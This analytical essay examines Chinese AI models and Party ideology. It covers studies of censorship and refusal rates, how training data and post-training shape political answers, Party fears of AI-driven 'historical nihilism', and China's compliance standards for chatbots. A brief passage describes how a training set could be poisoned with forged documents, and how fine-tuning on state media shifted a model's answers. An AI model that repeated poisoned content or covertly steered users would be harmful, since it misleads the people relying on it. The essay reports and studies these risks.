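Pan and Xu took their questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed. They asked most of their nine models each question 100 times. Baidu's and DeepSeek's models refused to answer about a third of the time, and Baichuan's refused 60 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

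Ito and Takaguchi tested 17 Chinese models, four Western ones and four that Japanese companies had adapted from Qwen. They drew their questions from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to match official requirements. Many are requests that a cautious model from any country might decline, such as how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 21 percent of the questions. Refusal rates among the Chinese models ranged from zero for one Baichuan model to 67 percent for one version of Qwen. The country where a company is based is therefore a poor guide to how any single model will respond.

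Liu and colleagues' test shows more clearly what Chinese developers restrict, because it swapped the city names in otherwise identical requests. The four Chinese models they tested refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of the same requests set abroad and 29 percent of those set in invented cities. Moonshot's Kimi gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

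The models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. Across all settings, they refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which targeted collective action more than criticism. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were unusually strict about politics in general, compared with other harmful requests. The gap between the Chinese and American groups was 18 percentage points, but with only eight models it could easily have arisen by chance.

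Counting refusals can also miss answers that deflect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers, for example by heavily qualifying their help, compared with 2 percent in English.

Some of these restrictions remain in adapted versions of the models. Of the four Japanese adaptations that Ito and Takaguchi tested, two never refused or hedged, one refused 11 percent of the questions, and one refused or hedged on 36 percent. One of the four generated a response calling Taiwan an inseparable part of China.

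Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, points to three European assessments and a chatbot in Uganda. The first assessment, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, gives examples of DeepSeek leaving out Estonian criticism of China that Western systems included. The intelligence service chose these examples, and they don't show how often the omissions occur. The second is Samokhodskyi's Ukraine test. The third, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, covered models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. CEPA quotes the report's finding that none were "completely free of Chinese information guidance".

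The Ugandan chatbot, Sunflower, is adapted from Qwen-3. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked it each question three times in Luganda. Sunflower gave balanced answers on Taiwanese history but repeated Beijing's narratives on other subjects. Wang adds that it softened criticism of Uganda's own government. According to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, China Media Project researchers also wrote the Swedish study, so the Swedish and Ugandan findings are not fully independent.

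### Does the corpus or post-training decide?

The best evidence about the models' training data comes from Waight and colleagues. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of China's state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, so they had probably seen that material in training.

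The team then tested how such text affects a model. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included relatively little Chinese, on state-scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar events, and on ordinary Chinese web text. Each copy then received standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

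The corpus can therefore shift a model's politics, and post-training that doesn't address the subject may leave the shift in place. A small amount of Chinese text can strongly affect answers in Chinese, so the content of that text matters more than the disputed 1.3 percent figure for its share of the corpus. State media can make up much more of the available text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that it accounted for as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. However, Waight and colleagues added their articles to a small model that had already finished its original training, and they acknowledge that they can't know how closely this resembles how companies train commercial models.

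Post-training complicates the argument because a developer can use it to get official answers, or refusals, from a model that has learned from foreign text. The model may still contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Three of the Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues correctly labelled 95 percent of the political criticism that did not involve organising people, but the Chinese models often refused to help write such criticism.

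Post-training can also work unevenly across languages. When Qwen was shown a march in support of the Dalai Lama, its English response described a "struggle for Tibetan autonomy", while its response in traditional Chinese mostly affirmed that China's territory was inviolable. Uneven post-training would explain this, but so would differences between the English and Chinese parts of the corpus.

Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations. They reasoned that if the corpus were the main cause of censorship, changing the language should greatly change a model's refusal rate. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese developers restrict particular subjects. The comparison is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused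 the restrictions, but it makes the corpus unlikely to be the only cause.

Some of the control is outside the model. Through Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30 percent of Ryan and colleagues' sensitive images, often returning an error message about "inappropriate content". It responded to far more on the American company's servers, so Alibaba's service was filtering inputs and outputs. The refusals that remained on those servers probably came from the model itself. GLM, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI, responded to almost everything on American servers, but it didn't respond to any image of Party leaders through Zhipu's own service.

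The effects of the corpus are harder to separate from those of post-training inside the model. All four of Ito and Takaguchi's Japanese adaptations had received further training on Japanese text, but only two lost their measurable restrictions, and the researchers could not identify why.

The claim about language has the firmest support of the three, and it holds for both American and Chinese models. Western models do lean against Beijing in many of their answers on subjects such as Taiwan, but several models from the same companies are more reluctant to help criticise Xi than to help criticise Western leaders. The claim about the corpus is strongest for American models answering in Chinese, where state media in the corpus appears to move their answers towards Beijing. It is weakest for Chinese models, which most people in China use, because their developers can override much of the corpus's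 influence.

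## Why does AI-generated history worry Party writers?

Study Times has tied AI to ideology directly at least once, in an article of 10 January 2025 that the search of its website missed. *Battling Nihilism* (Mittelstaedt 2025), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, summarises the article in English. The article warned that historical nihilism had become more "subtle and covert" (迂回隐性) in the age of AI. It argued that models learn from information the Party considers unreliable and then repackage nihilist accounts of the past, which may gradually lead audiences to reinterpret history and reach false conclusions. Mittelstaedt quotes only the phrase "subtle and covert" and does not name the article's author, so the article's authority is hard to judge.

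Three of the five methods the article lists produce false evidence. A deepfake puts invented words or actions into a recording of a real person. A language model can write a falsified text, such as a diary or a telegram, in the style of its supposed period, and an image generator can produce a photograph of an event that never happened. The other two, automated accounts and personalised recommendation, only spread material, and they work equally well with genuine and forged documents. Automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look common, and a recommendation system can find the people most likely to welcome it.

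Some Chinese scholars are calmer about synthetic images. Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi (2025), in *Deepfakes and the New Image Era of International Politics*, sort such images into propaganda, entertainment, criticism and deception, and think that only the last is meant to mislead. They mention a video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to announce a surrender. Hackers broke into a Ukrainian news outlet and put it on live television. Zelensky denied it himself, but nobody in a forged photograph from the 1940s can do that, so historical fakes may last longer than fakes of current events.

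The complaint about covertness predates ChatGPT. Hu Bocheng and Zhu Yitian (2021), in *On the Turn of Historical Nihilism to Image-Based Narrative*, already called nihilism in pictures "more covert". They listed old-fashioned tricks, such as attaching one person's deeds to another, and said that nihilists had turned to images partly because official ideological work had left them less room. Censorship may therefore explain much of the change, since jokes, pictures and hints remain after platforms delete open criticism of the Party's history.

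### What counts as historical nihilism?

A June 2015 survey of Chinese university students included a definition of historical nihilism as "using the negation of history to achieve the negation of reality", where "reality" means the present political order. Mittelstaedt reports that only 38 percent of the students understood the term this way, while 34 percent thought it meant just another view of history.

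Document No. 9, a confidential Party communiqué from 2013, gives examples of "historical nihilism" that can be made without any factual error, such as calling the socialist road a wrong turn or rejecting the accepted conclusions about historical events and people.

Party leaders have used the term "historical nihilism" since at least 1989. In a 2026 article in The China Journal, Mittelstaedt finds that before 2013 it mainly stigmatised unorthodox scholarship. The Party then recast nihilism as a threat to its own existence and wrote it into law, Party discipline, education and internet control. China made slander of "heroes and martyrs" punishable in 2018 and a crime in 2021. The authorities also opened a hotline for reporting nihilism in 2021, and platforms removed more than two million items.

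By early 2022 Party writers were describing historical nihilism as discredited and curbed. Zhang Bo and Qin Zhenyan (2022), in *Recent Trends and Features of Historical Nihilism*, agreed that it was under control overall but saw it returning in new forms. Official attention moved to "cultural nihilism", the denial of Chinese civilisation's worth or originality. The 2025 Study Times article presented historical nihilism as a threat again and gave AI as the reason.

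### The Soviet precedent and the three stages

The fear of collapse comes from the fall of the Soviet Union. In January 2013 Xi told the Central Committee that the complete rejection of Lenin, Stalin and Soviet history had thrown people's thinking into chaos. He said that Soviet Party organisations stopped functioning, the Party lost control of the army, and the country broke apart. Qiushi published a long version of the speech in 2019, and Palladium published an English translation in *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019). Xi gave the speech behind closed doors, and Palladium cautions that the text may have changed before publication.

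In *The Symptoms, Damages, and Lessons of Historical Nihilism*, Hu Zhongyue traces the collapse of the Soviet Union to attacks on its past leaders and history. Nikita Khrushchev attacked Stalin in a four-hour secret speech in 1956. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, critics moved on to Lenin, war heroes and the 1917 revolution, with help from newspapers, films and novels. In 1989 Soviet universities replaced the history of the Communist Party with general courses on twentieth-century social and political history. Hu asks what grounds the Party still had for ruling once its own members had discredited its record.

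Hu's account also contains evidence for other explanations of the Soviet collapse. The economy had nearly stopped growing, and corruption among officials was getting worse. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Party told people only good news and defended Stalin without admitting his errors, which Hu says encouraged the criticism it was meant to stop. Hu concedes that scholars disagree about why the Soviet Union fell. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* describes three decades of Chinese debate on the question.

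The comparison with AI is even weaker. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were leading the Soviet Communist Party when they reopened its history, and they didn't need a new technology or a foreign corpus to do it.

From many articles in Party publications, Mittelstaedt reconstructs a general theory of collapse in three stages:

1. Isolated cases of doubt appear.
2. Doubt spreads through mainstream society, with young people and young Party members especially vulnerable.
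3. So many people reject the whole system that it falls.

A well-known case of the first kind began in 2013, when two editors at the liberal journal Yanhuang Chunqiu questioned the story of the Five Heroes of Langya Mountain. In the official version, the soldiers fought the Japanese until their ammunition ran out, then jumped from the mountain to avoid surrender. The editors lost defamation cases and later lost their jobs. Party writers worry more about casual mockery. For example, a Beijing history teacher with over 13 million followers joked that the Great Leap Forward had helped with birth control. Party writers also describe a "Tacitus trap", in which people distrust a government whatever it does.

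The passages Mittelstaedt quotes offer more assertion than evidence that one stage leads to the next. But the scheme does show that AI would matter most in the second stage. The authorities could sue an editor and delete a post, but a chatbot can give the same doubtful account to millions of people in separate private conversations, with no author to punish and no public post to report. The authorities then have to control the company that runs the model.

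### One famine, three dangers

Party writing on AI and history tends not to distinguish between deliberate fabrication, accidental error and accurate accounts that contradict the official one. The famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrial growth and collective farming from 1958, shows why the distinction matters. Mittelstaedt puts the deaths in the tens of millions.

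Suppose an opponent of the Party uses a model to forge a telegram from 1960 in which a provincial leader orders troops to fire on starving villagers. The telegram is false even though the famine was real. Historians can expose it by comparing it with genuine records, provided they can see them. Critics of censorship share this worry. *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025), from the free-expression group Index on Censorship, warns about AI's effect on the past as archives become harder to access.

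A student who asks a chatbot about the famine in good faith may get the wrong years or a citation to a book that does not exist, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. In *AI Historiographical Thinking*, the Fudan University historians Xiao and Gao warn of this "data hallucination" and of cultural bias in historical data, but they also value AI's help in deciphering ancient scripts and combining sources. They want historians to understand the technology and keep their critical judgment. Accidental errors need not hurt the Party. The Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist also falsified history, but in a way that hid a political prisoner.

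In the third case, the chatbot correctly tells the student that government policy caused the famine and that tens of millions died, so there is no mistake for better data to correct. In Party terms, the answer becomes dangerous when it leads the student to doubt the Party's right to rule. The Party does not forbid the whole subject, since its own 1981 resolution on its history admits that the Great Leap caused serious losses.

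Opening archives and training models on a wider range of histories would make forgeries easier to expose and reduce errors. It would also produce more answers that contradict the official account even though they are accurate. Restricting the sources would reduce those answers, but it would make forgeries harder for both historians and models to detect.

### Poisoned data and "cognitive warfare"

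The Ministry of State Security's August 2025 warning about training data mainly concerned falsehood, but Zou reports that the ministry's list of pollutants included "biased viewpoints" alongside false information and fabricated narratives. A viewpoint can be biased without containing a false statement, so this item could cover an honest history of the famine. The ministry proposed closer supervision of data sources under existing law, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning.

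Unlike pollution, which can be accidental, data poisoning is deliberate. Lan Xinzhen (2025), in Beijing Review's *AI: from technology myth to security alarm*, describes it as a new form of cyberattack in which someone manipulates the data used to train a model. To poison a model's account of the famine, an attacker could put the forged telegram on many web pages and wait for developers to collect them. A model trained on those pages might then repeat the forgery to the student who asked in good faith, and to the student it would look like an ordinary error.

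The evidence for large effects comes mostly from outside politics. Zhang Xi, the cybersecurity professor who applied the warning to politics, cited a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. In another test, three altered image frames led self-driving cars to mistake pedestrians for rubbish bags, with collisions in 92 percent of cases. Researchers could measure the harm because diagnoses and image labels can be checked against a correct answer. The closest political test, by Waight and colleagues, used articles from Chinese state media and made a model's answers more favourable to Beijing.

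Zhang also wants criminal penalties for malicious poisoning and legal liability for contamination through negligence. If contamination includes text contrary to core socialist values, as Zhang's remarks suggest, a developer could be liable for training a model on accurate books that contradict those values.

The ministry had used more openly ideological language a month earlier, in July. It said that malicious actors could use AI to fabricate disinformation, steal data and incite ideological confrontation, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). This is close to what Chinese military and academic writers call "cognitive warfare" (认知战), the attempt to change how an opponent's people see the world and so how they act.

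Chinese scholars describe the same mechanism in ideological terms. Yang Xiaotong argues that generative AI can distort what whole groups believe and weaken their identification with mainstream values. Huang Dongxia (2025), in *The Turn of Historical Nihilism to Scene-Based Narrative*, gives more weight to emotion, arguing that immersive digital scenes make people feel they have experienced a version of the past, which affects their attachment to history as well as their knowledge of it. Fact-checking would do little to counter this emotional effect.

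The language of warfare fits the Zelensky video, a forged surrender that hackers broadcast during a war, much better than it fits a foreign model that learned about the famine from ordinary history books. Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi are cautious even about deepfakes, writing that technical difficulty, social conditions and countermeasures still limited the technology's use and that its role in information warfare needed further study. The technical limit is the most likely to weaken as image and video tools improve.

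### Can an accurate account be nihilist?

Critics object that the category of historical nihilism doesn't distinguish honest historians from forgers. Katie Stallard, a journalist who has written about the political use of history, told Coda Story that the Party classifies anything that challenges its version of history as nihilism. The Scholar's Stage's *A Note on “Historical Nihilism”* notes that historians who research the atrocities of the Mao years face the charge. It interprets the charge as an accusation of stripping history of its meaning, which would explain why accuracy is no defence. Even a correct count of the dead can make it harder to see the Great Leap as a painful step towards progress.

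One argument from the Party's side is about how historians use evidence. Hu complains that Soviet critics picked out dark episodes, ignored the main trend and took documents out of context. Xi likewise told officials to separate the essential from the nonessential when judging the years before reform. This standard is reasonable, since a list of true facts can mislead by what it omits. It applies equally to official history, as Hu's criticism of Brezhnev implies. It would also allow a chatbot to describe the famine in full if the chatbot gave the same attention to the period's achievements.

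Xi's other answer, which does not depend on method, was that the relationship between the periods before and after reform was a political question and not merely a historical one. He warned that enemies smeared the revolution to turn people against the Party. He was speaking only about how to judge those two periods. *The Process of Criticizing Historical Nihilism* (2026), which defends the Party's position, describes nihilism more broadly, as an erroneous trend that denies the achievements of revolution, construction and reform.

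If the test of a historical account is political, evidence can show that a telegram is forged or that a chatbot gave a student the wrong dates, but it can't settle whether a correct account of the famine is acceptable. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* traces the Party's claim to decide this to Document No. 9, under which, it says, only the Party can interpret history. Developers therefore have to check even a model's accurate answers against the Party's current judgment.

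## Why do the same publications want AI to strengthen China's discourse power?

If a language model passes on its maker's values, China has reason to guard against foreign models and to use its own to strengthen its discourse power. Study Times has printed both the warning about foreign models and advice on how to use the technology.

### Li Chunyan's advice to propaganda officials

Li Chunyan's article in Study Times urged propaganda officials to use tools such as ChatGPT to reach foreign audiences. Li argued that AI-generated content would bring "profound changes" to international communication, and that understanding the technology therefore mattered for China's overall strength and its "discourse right", another translation of discourse power (话语权). The article probably appeared in early January 2024, though Cai's report for the South China Morning Post, *Beijing must harness AI to boost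 China's image on the 'global stage'*, says only that it was published on a Friday.

Li warned that foreign media were already good at using AI to lead international debate, and wanted Chinese media to use it to identify their foreign audiences precisely and improve their messages. Li also expected tools like ChatGPT to help officials "tell China stories well", guide particular debates abroad and recognise ideological issues, although other Party writers accuse ChatGPT itself of hiding ideology.

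Li wanted editors and reporters to scrutinise their content more closely to make up for the "value defects" of AI-generated material, a phrase that Cai does not explain. Cai also reports that Li wanted officials to be "more cautious about censoring" such material. In English this could mean censoring less, but the call for closer scrutiny suggests that Li meant checking it more carefully.

Chinese chatbots of the time would have been of little use to an official drafting a reply to foreign criticism. When the South China Morning Post asked several of them political questions, they avoided answering or sent the questions for a security review.

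American models may have been better at adapting commentary for different foreign audiences. In *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Hu and Yan (2024), both of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 international news stories, with prompts that set different values. They found that Ernie's own values were closer to the ones China promotes, but that GPT-4 Turbo was better at taking on the values it was assigned. An editor writing for several foreign audiences needs a model that can do this. Both models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

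The ambition is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily that whoever opened up new areas of AI would have more discourse power internationally. In 2019 Xi told the Politburo to apply AI to gathering, producing and distributing news, and to keep algorithms under the Party's "mainstream values".

### Discursive power as national power

In an article available in English from CSIS as *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University explain why a chatbot might make a state more powerful. They divide power in newer fields of security into three kinds. Technical power comes from the technology itself, institutional power from international rules and standards, and discursive power from leading the debate. They consider discursive power the least conspicuous, but argue that a country needs all three to protect its interests.

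They write that with ChatGPT, discursive power works through conversation between a person and a machine. That power belongs to whoever sets the algorithms, because the algorithms shape both what goes into the machine and its "output preferences". They expect the resulting ideological penetration to be harder to notice than in earlier contests between states. On this view, a government can influence foreigners who never read its newspapers if they use its country's models.

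The definition complicates China's policy of encouraging open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, foreign developers can change the model's output preferences. Some Japanese adaptations of Qwen, for example, no longer had measurable restrictions. By the Huaqiao scholars' definition, the Japanese developers had taken over at least part of the discursive power.

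Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek, is more confident. He said in October 2025 that if China could help more countries build large models, "its influence will quickly increase". Whether that includes political influence depends partly on how much foreign developers retrain the models. The China Media Project's report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency found that cost and time discourage them from retraining thoroughly.

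### The "autonomous knowledge system"

The Party wants Chinese scholars to develop their own concepts as well as software. An "autonomous knowledge system" (自主知识体系) is a body of theory in philosophy and the social sciences that draws on China's experience. During a visit to Renmin University in Beijing in April 2022, Xi said that building a Chinese philosophy and social science ultimately meant building such a system. Hu Zhifeng (2026) quotes the speech in an article on Chinese communication studies.

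The project is partly about discourse power. In *From Local Knowledge to World Knowledge*, Jin Yongbing (2026) wants Chinese theory to break the West's "discourse monopoly" and become part of the world's common knowledge. Tang Aijun complains that foreigners describe China in borrowed terms, which leads to the same conclusion because China can replace those terms only if it has others to offer.

On 17 May 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, published an instruction from Xi to speed up the work, which Beijing Normal University's Party propaganda department reprinted for study. On 18 May the Central Party School's leadership responded in People's Daily with *Contributing the Party School's Strength to Building China's Autonomous Knowledge System* (2026). On 25 May the school's newspaper, Study Times, ran a front-page article by Zhang Donggang, Renmin University's Party secretary. The timing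 suggests the article was part of a campaign to carry out Xi's instruction.

Zhang (2026), in *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a two-way relationship. AI gives the social sciences new tools, and the social sciences guide AI so that it serves China's modernisation. Zhang calls AI a form of "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge once it becomes a force of production, and expects it to change scholarship in three ways:

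- **Research methods.** Scholars can study new subjects, such as how people interact with machines, and use new techniques, such as simulated societies. Knowledge can "emerge" from large amounts of data, which challenges the belief that nobody can know anything without a theory.
- **Production and distribution.** Individual scholars have worked like craftsmen in small workshops. AI can suggest topics to them by searching the literature and monitoring public opinion, and can translate their results for readers abroad.
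- **Evaluation.** Algorithms can check a paper's originality and measure its influence, including its visibility abroad. The data can build up into an "academic growth file" on each scholar.

Zhang presents the file as a way to track a scholar's work over time and help with personnel evaluation. A university could also use it to identify scholars whose research strays from official priorities. Zhang describes evaluation as a conductor's "baton" that steers scholars' choice of topics, so more detailed evaluation would give administrators more control over research.

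Zhang gives three examples of risk. Dependence on algorithms may weaken researchers' "subjectivity" (主体性), their standing as the people who judge and decide. Misuse of generated text may erode originality. Unequal access to the technology may worsen the "Matthew effect", in which those with the most resources gain still more. None of these risks is ideological, and a university administrator in almost any country could have raised them.

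The article then says that AI's help must serve the knowledge system and proceed "steadily, securely and under control". Control here means keeping a research programme on course, not stopping an AI system from resisting its operators.

Zhang says the knowledge system must be coherent, be based on serious scholarship and produce its own recognisable concepts, without which Chinese research will struggle to have influence at home or abroad. But if knowledge "emerges" from data, as the article says it can, it will also reflect the concepts in that data, and much of the available data is in English.

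### Zheng Yongnian and "intellectual colonialism"

Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, thinks this is already a serious problem. He explained why in an interview with the South China Morning Post on 15 September 2025, republished in Sinification's *Sinicising AI*. Western scholars built the social sciences by studying Western societies, and Chinese scholars learned their theories and used them to interpret evidence from China. Chinese researchers also publish their best work in English, because the journals they most respect are Western. AI models learn from this literature, a process Zheng calls "feeding", and spread its concepts faster than any textbook could.

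Building a model in China does not solve the problem. Zheng calls DeepSeek a success but says it produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT. Relying on either would therefore continue what Zheng calls colonisation.

Evidence of censorship in Chinese models does not refute this claim, because DeepSeek can refuse to discuss Tiananmen and still explain a Chinese village association as a weak form of "civil society". Zheng objects to that concept because it implies that society stands in opposition to the state, whereas in China the two have no clear boundary. Researchers could test the claim by asking models to explain Chinese institutions and counting whose concepts they use.

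Zheng wants scholars to write better Chinese social science first, so that there is good material to feed into a model. Zheng's example is Fei Xiaotong, who used Western methods to study Chinese village life in the Republican era, before 1949. Zheng does not reject Western scholarship, and says Chinese people accepted its theories because they found the logic convincing.

Zheng is scathing about much of the work so far, saying that many universities claim to have already built an independent knowledge system but "they are talking to ...", and that some economics books merely replace the word "Western" in the title with "Chinese". Zheng does not name Renmin University, which since 2023 has led an alliance of universities working on the project. According to Huanqiu, the alliance has held 11 launch events, announced more than 70 major results and opened a digital platform called Academic World.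 These totals do not show whether scholars elsewhere use the concepts.

Other Chinese scholars doubt the whole idea. Sinification notes that the international relations scholar Yan Xuetong regards a separate "China school" in his field as political vanity. The economist Zhang Weiying attributes the search for Chinese theories to a "resentment complex". In praising Fei, Zheng also concedes that methods developed in the West can explain a Chinese village well, which weakens the strongest version of the argument.

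### What the state has built

State media began with tools for their own industry. In 2023 People's Daily released Brain AI+ (大脑AI+) and said its priority was a "mainstream values corpus" (主流价值语料库), according to a May 2024 article by the China Media Project. The newspaper has also made datasets from its own articles and from Xi's political writings. A scientist at its research laboratory compared training a model to raising a child, whose early surroundings decide what kind of person it becomes. Xinhua produced AI Check (新华较真), which checks text for political mistakes. One Xinhua editor said the editorial staff used it every day.

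The case for these corpora rests partly on the doubtful 1.3 percent figure. In February 2024 People's Data, a subsidiary of People's Daily, said this was the Chinese share of roughly five billion pieces of data available for training language models. People's Data used the figure to warn of political risk from foreign sources, while People's Daily was making the kind of corpus that would reduce that risk.

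The best-known state model is probably less ideological than its reputation suggests. In May 2024 a research academy under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a model trained partly on "Xi Jinping Thought", the official name for Xi's doctrine. Fortune (2024) reported that the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal called it "Chat Xi PT". But six of its seven databases dealt mostly with information technology, according to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. Table.Media (2024) describes the model as an aid to digital administration in which Xi's philosophy is secondary.

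The number of databases does not show how much text each one held or how heavily the developers relied on it. Language Log's *AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* quotes another newspaper report that describes Xi's philosophy as part of the model's core content. The model was still in internal testing when it was announced, so it had no public audience to persuade.

Xinhua Yudian, an AI news agent that Xinhua launched on 26 June 2026, fits the nickname much better. Xinhua's online subsidiary told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that it planned to invest more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million) in the project. The filing described an agent for studying, researching and spreading Xi Jinping Thought, according to InfoQuest's *China Prepares to Fund an AI Agent to Spread Xi Jinping's Ideology* (2026). Xinhua's launch notice lists functions such as learning theory, answering questions about the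 news, checking information and drafting articles. Xinhua's president, Fu Hua, said the agency would keep training the model with an emphasis on political theory, mainstream values and reliable information.

Other corpora are meant for developers in general. One of these, the "Chinese Internet Basic Corpus", had reached version 4.0 by September 2026. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a translation blog, links to an entry that describes the corpus as serving both ideological purity and better performance in Chinese. These aims can conflict, because removing politically unacceptable text makes a corpus safer for the Party but leaves a model with less to learn from.

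The state's largest data programme has a more practical purpose. By December 2026 the National Data Administration had guided 106 industry consortia in building datasets, chosen 140 pilot organisations and set up a data-labelling network in 39 cities, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). An official said the aim was to match the supply of data to how people use AI. Sing Tao Daily (2026) interprets China's push for datasets with "Chinese characteristics" as an attempt to break the dominance of English and Western thinking and gain discourse power. That may well be one motive, but factories and hospitals also need Chinese data for reasons unrelated to ideology.

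### Guiding the user instead of refusing

These tools suit what the China Media Project calls "information guidance" (舆论导向), the Party's policy of steering public opinion. In its report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, the project distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from guidance, which selects and arranges the information people receive. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that AI helps the authorities move from blocking content to shaping how people think.

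The China Media Project tested iFlytek's chatbot Spark in 2024 and found censorship. Spark described in detail the work of Zhong Nanshan, a doctor celebrated for fighting SARS in 2003, but said it had no information about Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the official cover-up of the disease.

Spark can guide users without making false statements. When the researcher complained about China's rate of development, Spark credited the country's achievements to its people and the Party's leadership, listed ways to raise concerns with government departments, and encouraged the researcher to focus on self-improvement.

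Guidance is also a way to reach foreigners. The report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency cites a December 2024 proposal from a journal under the Party's Propaganda Department. In it, a journalism professor at Fudan University proposed using generative AI to offer an alternative to "Western-centrism", with answers tailored to different foreign audiences.

### Does tight control make a model less persuasive abroad?

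Party-aligned scholars argue that ChatGPT persuades people because it sounds neutral and admits its limits. If they are right, a Chinese model that repeats official phrases should persuade fewer people than one that sounds independent.

Zheng argues that a country gains soft power only if people read what it writes, understand it, accept it and pass it on to others, and that China has problems at all four stages. A chatbot that refuses a question gives the user nothing to read. An answer in official slogans may be easy to understand but hard to accept. A well-guided answer could succeed at every stage, so refusals and slogans probably damage China's discourse power more than control itself does.

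The China Media Project's tests of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrate the difference. Without internet access, the model closely followed government narratives and recommended no Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The online version gave balanced answers on some subjects, but its top recommendation was consistently a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by universities with links to official messaging. The online version sounds more persuasive, though the tests did not measure the effect of its answers on readers.

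Commercial pressure inside China favours the cruder kind of control, because developers have a strong reason to block anything risky and much less reason to worry about whether readers abroad find the answers convincing. In 2023, an article generated by iFlytek's Spark model was found to insult Mao, and the company lost $1.6 billion in market value.

Chinese models have spread despite tight control. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Developers choose Qwen because it is cheap and capable, and many build products unrelated to politics. A Brazilian legal research service built on Qwen helps Alibaba's reputation but does little for China's discourse power unless its users ask about China.

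Neither Li's advice, as Cai reports it, nor Zhang Donggang's list of risks mentions that control might make a model less persuasive. *Technology, Civilization, and Systems*, a review of Chinese research on international communication in 2025, comes a little closer. It describes a shift from persuading foreigners with facts to seeking an emotional response, and from stories about the nation to stories about its civilisation. The shift suggests some dissatisfaction with the old approach, but the review presents it as progress in theory and does not call for looser control.

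Zheng admitted most plainly that using political or ideological language to describe China's success in reducing poverty "bars others from learning from us," and recommended academic language instead. Zheng was talking about scholarship, and to a Hong Kong newspaper rather than a Party one, but the point also applies to a model trained to use the Party's vocabulary.

The internet regulator seems to understand that this vocabulary can put foreigners off. In 2025 it published an AI safety framework in Chinese and English. The Chinese text warns that illegal content from AI models could threaten "ideological security", but the report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency found that the English version leaves the phrase out. An expert opinion published with the framework says that the framework aims to win international trust and help Chinese AI expand globally. That aim gave the regulator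 a reason to remove the phrase on purpose, though the omission could also be a translation error.

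## How did core socialist values become tests that models must pass?

Upholding the Party's core socialist values became a legal duty for chatbot companies on 15 August 2023, when China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Two technical documents then set sample sizes and pass marks for testing compliance. TC260-003 appeared in February 2024, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has been in force since 1 November 2025.

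### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The Cyberspace Administration approved the measures in May 2023 and issued them jointly with six other government bodies on 10 July, according to the order announcing them. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

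Article 4 of the interim measures lists five duties, the first of which is to uphold core socialist values and not generate prohibited content, beginning with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The other four concern discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of individuals, and the transparency and accuracy of the service. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to complete a safety assessment and filing (备案). The measures do not define that phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone would be hard to exclude.

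Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibilities of a content producer, so a company cannot treat its chatbot's answers as merely the user's speech. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, fix the problem through measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there is and how workers labelled it.

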